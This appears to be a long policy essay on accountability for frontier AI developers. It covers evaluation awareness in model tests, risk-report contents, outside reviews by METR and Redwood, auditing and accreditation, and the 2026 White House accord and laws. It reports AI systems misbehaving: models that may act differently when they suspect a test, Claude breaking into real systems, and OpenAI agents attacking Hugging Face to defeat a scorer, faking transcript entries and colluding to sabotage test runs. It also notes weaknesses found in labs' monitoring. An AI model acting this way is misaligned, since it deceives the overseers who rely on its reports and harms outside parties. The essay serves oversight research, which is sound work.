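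The model's suspicion of being tested weakens the sandbox evidence. In an automated audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts showed such signs, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a British government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

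A simple calculation shows why the size of this share matters. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so that all its misbehavior occurs in the other cases. Then:

rate when unsuspecting = rate in tests ÷ share of tests in which it is unsuspecting

If the model suspects 43% of the tests, the rate of 3.1% rises to 3.1% ÷ 57%, or about 5.4%. If it suspects 96%, the rate could be as high as 3.1% ÷ 4%, or about 78%. The figures come from three different tests, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But they show that the sandbox result is still useful if the model suspects 43% of the tests, and sets almost no limit on the rate if it suspects 96%.

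This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. Suspicion could even make it less careful than it would be if it believed the systems were real. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, Claude broke into real systems after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. cheema found little or no estimate from Anthropic of how much suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The company could run the same scenarios with the signs of a test removed and publish both rates.

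In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low but complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". The evidence supports a comparison better than an absolute rating. Mythos 5.2 appears to behave about as well in tests as Opus 5.5 and much better than Mythos 5. The further conclusion that a catastrophe is unlikely depends on monitoring and on the limits of the model's covert abilities, which test results alone cannot establish.

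### A list of contents

A sound report should let readers who disagree with its conclusion find exactly where they disagree. The table lists what such a report needs for each risk and compares this with Anthropic's policy, which is unusually detailed.

| Item | What to include | Does Anthropic's policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The harm, the models and the period | Yes |
| Estimate and range | The residual risk and how far it could be wrong | In part. It requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no number or range. |
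| Assumptions | What must be true for the estimate to hold | Only as part of the general reasoning |
| Tests not run | Relevant tests that the company skipped or could not do, and why | No |
| Known safeguard failures | What failed, for how long, and who could have exploited it | Yes, for noteworthy departures from earlier descriptions |
| Dissent | Unresolved objections from staff or reviewers | Not in public. Executives, the board and the Trust receive internal feedback. |
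| Decision | What the company did, and why the benefits justified the risk | Yes |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the risk, and when | In part. Two named offices approve the whole report. |
| Reopening | What would make the company decide again | In part. A significantly more capable model requires a new analysis. |

Known safeguard failures are probably the most awkward item to publish. Anthropic published one in August. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to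 the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These figures show both the size of the gap and how much apparent misuse the company still had to explain. A sentence about "a temporary limitation in filter coverage" would have been true, but readers could have learned almost nothing about either from it.

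The next example uses the invented company from the risk register. A bad entry in its report might read:

> We tested our layered safeguards extensively and found no significant issues. We assess the residual risk of serious misuse as low and will continue to monitor it.

It contains nothing that anyone could prove wrong. A better entry would be:

> We estimate that people will succeed in serious misuse of our public product 0.08 times a year (range 0.02 to 0.32). That is about an 8% chance of at least one success within a year, and our limit is 10%. At the top of the range, the chance is 27%. We assume that identity checks halve the number of attempts and that skilled attackers get past our filters no more often than other people. We have not tested the second assumption. In our only test of both filters together, 40 of 500 attempts got past them. One tester expects skilled attackers to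 succeed half the time, which would raise the rate to 0.5 a year. Maria Lindqvist, our chief product officer, accepted this risk on March 3 for three months. She went ahead even though the top of the range is above our limit, because we can withdraw the product within an hour. By March 31, skilled attackers will make 100 attempts to get past the filters. If more than 10 succeed, the risk exceeds our limit and we will suspend the release.

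The second entry is less reassuring. A reader might well conclude that Lindqvist should have waited for the test, but would know what to object to and whom to ask.

### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the Hugging Face attack that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in its full report it wrote only that they "could" have. That word can decide whether a company has admitted a mistake, because "could" is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably, while "should" implies that the response fell short of some standard and gives the company a reason to find out which one.

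OpenAI may have had a fair reason for the weaker word, since the full report focuses on technical lessons and the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. But OpenAI says in the summary that weaknesses in its response contributed to the attack, so anyone who read only the full report's sentence would miss an important admission.

Both sentences also have "signals" as their subject, and neither identifies a decision. Both refer to "the benefit of hindsight", although nobody needed hindsight in late May to see that agents were using the internet without permission. A more accountable sentence would be: "On June 27, our on-call staff knew that agents were moving through our network, and we should have required them to stop the test." This identifies the decision and the missing rule, so the company can later report whether it has introduced that rule.

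### Do published reports make companies safer?

The argument for publication runs through the people who write the reports as well as those who read them:

1. Staff check their reasoning more carefully when they expect outsiders to examine it.
2. Outsiders find some of the mistakes that remain.
3. The company corrects those mistakes, because ignoring them would cost it trust.
4. The corrections prevent more harm than publication causes.
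5. So published reports make the company safer.

Anthropic's incidents offer some support for the effect on staff. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the first search had missed. METR is an outside expert organization with special access, though, and a public report may have a weaker effect.

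METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that outsiders can find something to dispute, but it is harder to show that a company changes its decisions as a result. Four days after METR published those doubts, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, after judging that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects to that judgment, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The policy's threshold involves a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which may not be quite the same measure. Anthropic may be right, but its critics could not make it reconsider.

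A company can also disclose selectively, because it decides which failures are noteworthy and readers cannot ask about a failure they have never heard of. Even a full disclosure can go unnoticed. Most coverage of the August report led with the new misalignment rating, while Constantin considered the gap in the biological filters more serious. A fixed list of contents makes omissions easier to see, and a reviewer with the private version can check whether the public version gives a fair picture.

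Liability gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. In court, a plaintiff can quote "we should have stopped the test" or an estimate of 0.08 successes a year that turned out to be too low. This is probably the hardest objection to answer while reports are voluntary, because the most candid company exposes itself to the most criticism. If every developer had to give an estimate with a range, none would gain by leaving it out.

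Reports can also help attackers, depending on what they disclose and when. Publishing the disguise that gets past a filter would be reckless, but publishing how often testers got past it reveals much less. Anthropic described the gap in its biological filters about four months after closing it. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but still described what Claude had done. A company could use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. A good way to guard against this is to have reviewers check the redactions, as Anthropic (2025) did in its 2025 pilot when it asked METR and its own stress-testing team whether they were appropriate.

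A report written after a decision may serve only to justify it. Customers and staff were already using many of the models in the August report when it appeared, and the policy allows up to six months between reports. People writing that late know what the company chose and have little reason to conclude that it chose badly. A company can avoid much of this problem by writing the internal version first. The executive would read the estimate, the untested assumptions and the tester's objection before deciding, and the company would publish the same text afterwards with its redactions marked. Reviewers could then compare the two versions to see whether anyone had softened the wording after the decision.

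## Sharing findings with outside challengers, auditors and accreditors

A reviewer can compare the internal and published versions of a risk report only if the company supplies the internal one. Outsiders also rely on the company for most of their other evidence. They should base their requests on the question they are trying to answer.

### Who answers which question

An external challenger checks whether a company's argument about a risk is right. An external auditor checks whether the company meets stated criteria, such as the rules in its own safety framework, and gives a formal opinion. An accreditor checks whether the auditor is competent and impartial enough to do the audit.

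A certifier is an auditor that checks companies against a published standard and gives a certificate to those that pass. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Their work is similar to a challenger's, but they may know weapons secrets that private experts don't.

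In the invented company from the risk register, an executive accepted a misuse risk of 0.08 successes a year, while one tester believed the true figure was 0.5. An outside challenger, an auditor and an accreditor would each look at this case differently.

| Role | Question | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Do skilled attackers get past the filters more often than the company assumes? | The full estimate with its assumptions, the filters to attack, and time with the staff who made the estimate |
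| Government tester | How much would the model help someone build a weapon? | The model without its filters, before release |
| Auditor | Did the company test its filters together before every release, as its policy requires? | Logs, interviews, a list of all releases, and the freedom to choose which ones to check |
| Certifier | Does the company's way of managing AI meet the standard? | Policies, minutes, internal audit reports, and signs that staff follow them |
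| Accreditor | Do the auditors understand AI, and could they afford to fail a client? | The audit firm's files, staff qualifications and sources of income |

An auditor and a challenger can reach different conclusions. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company ran a joint test before every release, even if the attacks in those tests were unrealistic. A challenger could show that the estimate is wrong even though everyone followed the policy.

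Outsiders also need the right to publish their findings, because otherwise the company can hide a bad result. The company can fairly remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but outsiders should be free to say that the published version leaves out something important.

Companies need to act on findings as well as publish them. Suppose a challenger makes 100 skilled attempts to get past the filters and 45 succeed. The finding should go to the head of misuse prevention, who owns the risk, and to the executive who accepted it. The owner might have ten days to agree with the result or dispute it with evidence, and then a deadline for the repair. If the owner misses either deadline, the finding goes to the board. The challenger repeats the attack before anyone closes the finding.

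### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents clearly defy their developers' intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, The Decoder reported. The next day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits, for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI suggested the last question.

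OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore challenge OpenAI's account of its agents but not of its management.

Within those limits, they had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model.

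The investigators concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked, not to steal solutions to the test, as early coverage had reported. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that would prove success. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. The attack was largely an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had not actually set up.

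At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which displayed one command while the computer ran another. All the faked entries the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. Some agents persuaded others to ruin their own chances on the test to gain information for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical.

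These findings affect what OpenAI should fix. A company that blames theft might only hide the answers better. If the motive was to fool the scorer, the company should also remove the impossible tasks and stop treating an agent's transcript as a reliable record of what the agent did.

Three people could not read all this material. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even at an average of 2 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years to read at 20,000 tokens an hour. The investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

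They checked how complete their data was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The broad findings are probably sound, but individual anecdotes and small percentages deserve more caution.

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. For the third visit, OpenAI provided another 1,196, some of them duplicates. Greenblatt said the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" during that last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had kept to the two days it originally planned, the investigators might have published a seriously mistaken account.

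OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

More unusually, they disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The investigators' own disclosure supports this objection, since outsiders who need another invitation have a reason to be polite even if they are unpaid.

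### METR's reviews of Anthropic

At OpenAI, the investigators reconstructed events from raw data, while METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from an argument the company has written. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument can work faster, but may overlook a risk that the company left out.

For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and explained how its two reviews differed. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the later version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March 3 version, METR found the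 evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR kept that conclusion after updating the review to account for planned changes to the report. The risk could still be very low, since METR's conclusion is about the strength of the argument. But a company that relies on the argument to release a model should either strengthen it or explain why it can proceed without it.

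A challenger can also attack the safeguards directly. METR lists two three-week exercises of this kind. In March, one of its staff found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found a number of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring systems. A company can act on findings like these more easily than on doubts about an argument, because it can assign someone to fix each weakness by a set date, and the challenger can try the attack again.

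METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR reported having more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. It wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments. Comparing several companies in one report also helps because a company that refuses to take part is easy to notice.

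### What an auditor's opinion adds

Companies call many kinds of outside work assessments, but most of it is not auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, excludes broader auditing practices and checks of regulatory compliance from its report on outside assessments.

Suppose a tester reports that 40 of 500 attacks got past both filters. This test result describes what happened under certain conditions, and readers must decide whether 40 is too many. An auditor might instead conclude that in six of ten cases the company broke its own policy by not testing its filters together before release. To do so, the auditor needs a written rule, enough evidence to apply it and the willingness to sign a conclusion that others will rely on.

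Financial auditors have standard ways to state their conclusions. A clean opinion means the accounts meet the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they do so except on a stated point, and an adverse opinion means they fail to meet the criteria. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence issue a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion. The disclaimer would be especially useful in AI auditing. If a company withheld its monitoring logs, the auditor could refuse to give an opinion instead of publishing a vague but favorable one.

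The most developed plan for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published when AVERI launched in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Fortune (2026) compares Level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use, with some testing but limited access. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. A Level 4 audit should be trustworthy even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, so that countries could rely on it in a treaty. The proposal treats Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

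An audit's level describes how certain its findings are, not how safe the model is. A Level 4 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible, while a Level 1 audit of a very safe company might find no problems but could not rule out that the company had hidden some. The investigation at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of this scale for independence because the company set its scope and provided all the data, although the investigators had exceptional access to private reasoning.

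### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose an AI company's safeguards have a serious flaw, and that any one auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company can quietly hire up to five auditors, one after another, and publish the first clean opinion, its chance of getting one is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. The company would not need to bribe anyone. A rule requiring it to disclose every audit it starts, including any it ends early, could prevent it from doing this.

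An audit can still be useful when the company being audited pays for it, as companies do for financial audits, but the people whose decisions the auditor examines should not appoint or pay the auditor. A board committee could appoint the auditor for a fixed term and publish its reasons for any dismissal. A stronger arrangement would be for a regulator or industry body to assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

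Independence also requires that outside auditors own no shares in the company and sell it no other services. The limits on internal auditors' past work, including the cooling-off period, should apply to outside auditors too. A firm that gets half its income from one developer may find it hard to give that client a failing audit, even if it meets all these conditions.

METR avoids the payment problem by refusing fees and relying on donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs developers to give it access. A right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill would address this better than more donations to auditors.

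A stock exchange could also require audits. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed rules for an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. An exchange's rules normally cover only the companies listed on it, so a developer could avoid these by listing elsewhere. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a White House pledge on independent audits.

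### Who checks the auditors

Older industries have a formal chain for deciding whom to trust, and part of that chain now covers AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage its AI. To meet the standard, an organization must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results and correct failures.

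A certifier audits the organization against these requirements. An organization that passes gets a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit.

A national accreditation body then checks the certifier. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and in the United States it is the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Their assessors examine the certifier's files and watch some of its audits. Accreditation bodies also review one another, which helps a certificate issued in one country gain acceptance in another.

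Suppose the invented company holds this certificate, and skilled attackers then succeed with half their attempts to misuse its model. Everyone in the chain may still have done their job:

- The company assessed the risk, used its own criteria to decide that 0.08 successes a year was acceptable, and recorded who accepted it.
- The certifier confirmed that the company had a process for doing this and that staff followed it in the cases it sampled.
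- The accreditation body confirmed that the certifier's auditors were qualified and spent enough time on the audit.

None of them attacked the filters. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, because it covers organizations of every kind, including a shop that uses a chatbot. The certificate is good evidence that a company manages its AI in an organized way, but weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

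Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate from an accredited certifier. The gap in its biological-weapons filters on contractors' platforms opened that May and lasted almost a year. A customer who took the certificate as proof that the filters worked everywhere would have been wrong. That doesn't necessarily mean the certifier made a mistake, since it may never have examined those platforms.

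A certificate could be more informative if the standard covered the dangers of frontier models. Research on connecting standards to these dangers has begun. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares developers' safety frameworks with international standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a specialized framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It would cover biological and cybersecurity threats, among others.

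General standards also need translating into questions an assessor can answer. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to write open specifications for this purpose. For instance, "treat risks appropriately" might become a requirement to attack all the filters together at least 500 times and report how many attacks succeed. A challenger could then dispute the figure of 500, and an auditor could check whether the company had reached it.

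### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body that would, among other things, decide who is qualified to audit frontier developers. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP report, traces the idea to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers.

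The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch an AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. As of early December, the companies had apparently not launched the group.

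*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the fullest account of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises and create a qualification scheme for auditors. In this last role it would act much like an accreditor.

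In September, the working group had still not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Stan adds that the Authority's enforcement powers were unclear.

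The plan, as reported, is weaker than the comparison with FINRA implies. FINRA can fine or expel its members, the SEC supervises it, and US law requires most brokerage firms to join. The Authority would apparently start without a government supervisor. If it could only publish standards, a developer that disliked the result of an audit could leave.

The people it chooses could also have conflicting roles. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. 李 notes that the group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano both have rare expertise, but Barnes would be advising a body that might decide whether METR or its competitors could work as auditors, and Christiano already has duties at one of the companies that body would cover.

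Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It wants standards that are mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government. This is a good reason not to leave the Authority's standards entirely to its founders, but not to oppose the Authority as a first step. A shared incident form and a public list of qualified auditors would be useful even if a government later took over. The danger is that lawmakers will treat a weak industry body as a reason to do nothing more.

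### Why inside checks need outside ones

A company with good reviewers, internal auditors and an active board committee may wonder what outsiders would add. The reasoning is:

1. Everyone inside a company depends on it for their pay, their position or their information.
2. Internal reviewers, auditors and directors can therefore share a mistake with the people they check.
3. Outsiders who depend less on the company will find some of these shared mistakes, if they have enough access.
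4. The company will act on what they find, or someone can make it act.
5. The benefits outweigh the costs.
6. So internal accountability needs outside checks.

The first two premises are easy to accept because employees hold shares and directors rely on executives. But they don't imply that insiders will miss everything important. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had recognized the problem but lacked the power to fix it. An outsider without power could have given the same warning with the same result.

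METR's work supports the third premise. Its staff found new weaknesses in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both companies presumably have strong reasons to look for such weaknesses themselves. But outsiders can share insiders' mistakes, because few people have the necessary skills and they often come from the same companies, as Brundage did. A company that always invites the same challenger will tend to get the same kind of challenge, so it should sometimes choose someone who disagrees with its whole approach.

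The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. Outsiders can create bad publicity, but they usually cannot delay a release. For example, METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold did not delay Mythos 5.2. A company could give outsiders' findings more weight by agreeing in advance to return the release decision to the board after certain results, such as an adverse opinion or a successful attack on its main safeguards.

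The Frontier Model Forum speaks for the companies under assessment, but it is right that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and cannot replace them. Wijk and colleagues had six days, while OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning in May. Outsiders can do far more if internal auditors have already collected the logs, recorded the decisions and listed what they could not check.

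### Secrets, security, scarce auditors and false comfort

Companies worry that outsiders will reveal trade secrets. An auditor can avoid most of this risk by publishing an opinion without the evidence behind it, as financial auditors do. This is harder for challengers because readers need to see their reasoning. At OpenAI, investigators paraphrased some of the agents' thoughts and marked where they did so, which kept the meaning without revealing the exact text. The company should have to give a reason for each redaction, and the outsider should decide how to describe what is missing.

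Security is a more serious concern, because an outside group that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public systems methodically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The access limits that Gomez and colleagues propose for internal auditors would also reduce this risk if applied to outsiders, who would still need to be free to choose what to examine.

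A shortage of qualified auditors limits how quickly audits can spread, and Fortune reports that finding enough of them is one of AVERI's difficulties. AI companies can pay such people more than an audit firm can. An audit team can combine specialists so that no one needs every skill. AI tools can handle much of the workload, but if an auditor uses the developer's own model, as the investigators did at OpenAI, a flaw in that model could affect both the evidence and the audit. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be safer.

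If a law suddenly required audits of every developer, unqualified firms would probably offer to do them. Accreditors would then matter more. Lawmakers should start by requiring audits of only the few most capable models while the auditing profession grows.

Even a qualified auditor can give false comfort. Suppose 20% of releases have a serious flaw, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 60% of the flaws, the chance that a release with a clean opinion has a serious flaw is:

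(20% × 40%) ÷ (20% × 40% + 80%) = 9%

If the auditors find only 10% of the flaws, the chance is 18%, hardly better than with no audit. Readers would see the same clean opinion from this weaker audit as from a stronger one. A company that relaxed its own checks because of the weaker audit could easily end up with a higher risk than before.

Auditors can help by stating what methods they used, what they could not examine and which kinds of flaw they would probably have missed. They can also test how well they find flaws. For example, a company's internal auditors could secretly plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of its safeguards. If the outside team found only one, the board would know not to rely much on that team's clean opinion.

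## What laws and public pledges require

Few laws require a frontier developer to have its safeguards audited, let alone to check how good its auditors are. Most internal checks are voluntary, and the company can usually drop them. Three laws and one accord now limit that freedom to different degrees: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

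| Instrument | What the company must have inside | Who receives its reports | What can follow if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | The company's own board committee | No stated consequence |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model, and assigned responsibilities from the board down | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. |
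| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal governance, and an anonymous channel for staff | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same framework as in California | The public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

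In Bovens's terms, the accord sets up a forum inside each company, and the three laws add one outside it.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on September 29, 2026, together with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promises to:

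1. run controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking systems "in unintended ways"
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls operate as intended
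4. have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The first promise also covers training, when a company may have little legal duty to anyone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a promise that applied only after release would not have covered the event that did most to prompt the accord.

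Under the third promise, an auditor checks whether controls operate as intended but does not have to assess whether they are good enough. The auditor could truthfully give a clean report on the invented company's two filters even though they share a weakness. None of the four promises requires anyone to estimate the residual risk or to name the person who accepted it. The committee can hardly ensure that problems get fixed unless it can hold up a release, but each company will have to decide whether to give it that power.

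The accord changes little for the companies that already had most of these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees for safety, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies already take some of the steps or had promised to. The accord could change more at Meta, whose 2025 framework gave internal auditors no role in AI risk, and at xAI, whose framework named nobody who could veto a release. SpaceX would also need directors who are independent of Elon Musk in practice.

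### Deadlines in December and January

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Commitment |
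|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors that checks whether the company has kept its promises |

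Oddly, companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the deadline for writing their own standards for the controls. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but cannot judge the controls until those standards are written. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) also reports that the companies and the government have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep all five commitments without ever receiving an auditor's conclusion.

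The companies also had only four weeks to find auditors in a field with few qualified ones. The accord's clause on auditors doesn't require any qualifications. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) points to a "giant loophole" in the deal and raises the question of who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still fair, because a company that can choose any auditor can pick a lenient one.

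Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding even with its new dates. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026), but none of the four promises gives one company a right to inspect another. The most likely consequence of a missed deadline is embarrassment. Outsiders may not notice some failures, because a company has to announce its roadmap but doesn't have to announce that it has hired an auditor.

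Another set of promises followed within a day. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

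### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate those models, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could cause large-scale harm), protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. A code of practice published a month earlier explains how a company can meet them.

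Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties the code covers and show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, and Meta declined to sign.

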